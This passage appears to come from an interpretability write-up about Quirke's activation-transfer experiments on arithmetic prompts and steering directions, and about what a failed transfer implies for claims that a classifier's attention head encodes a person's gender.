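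To test whether the leading head carries an instruction such as "add these times", as these results might suggest, Quirke moved its activity from an addition problem into a matching subtraction problem. The log probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209, which looks like a successful transfer. But the corresponding rise was larger, at 1.338, when the activity came from a problem with the same operation as the target. Addition was therefore not responsible for the effect, and the head's activity evidently carried something general about the source prompt.

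The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. No head that Quirke tested showed clean transfer. In some cases the transferred activity had almost no effect, and in others it lowered the score of the source problem's answer.

These failures don't prove that the models lack a transferable state. Quirke checked the method on a known internal direction for a task. Adding this direction raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, an intervention overrode the prompt's instruction in one of three training runs, the one that had formed a strong, compact state for the operation. The method can therefore detect some transferable states, but nobody has shown that it would detect one in the attention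 heads of the larger models.

How much a failed transfer matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that a classifier uses pronouns to recognise surgeons, then showing that a head's activity changes with the pronoun and that this change affects the prediction is relevant evidence, even if the head's state works only in its original context. The claim that the head represents "this person is a man" is stronger. If it is true, copying the head's activity from a man's biography into a woman's should change the prediction more than copying it from another woman's biography would.
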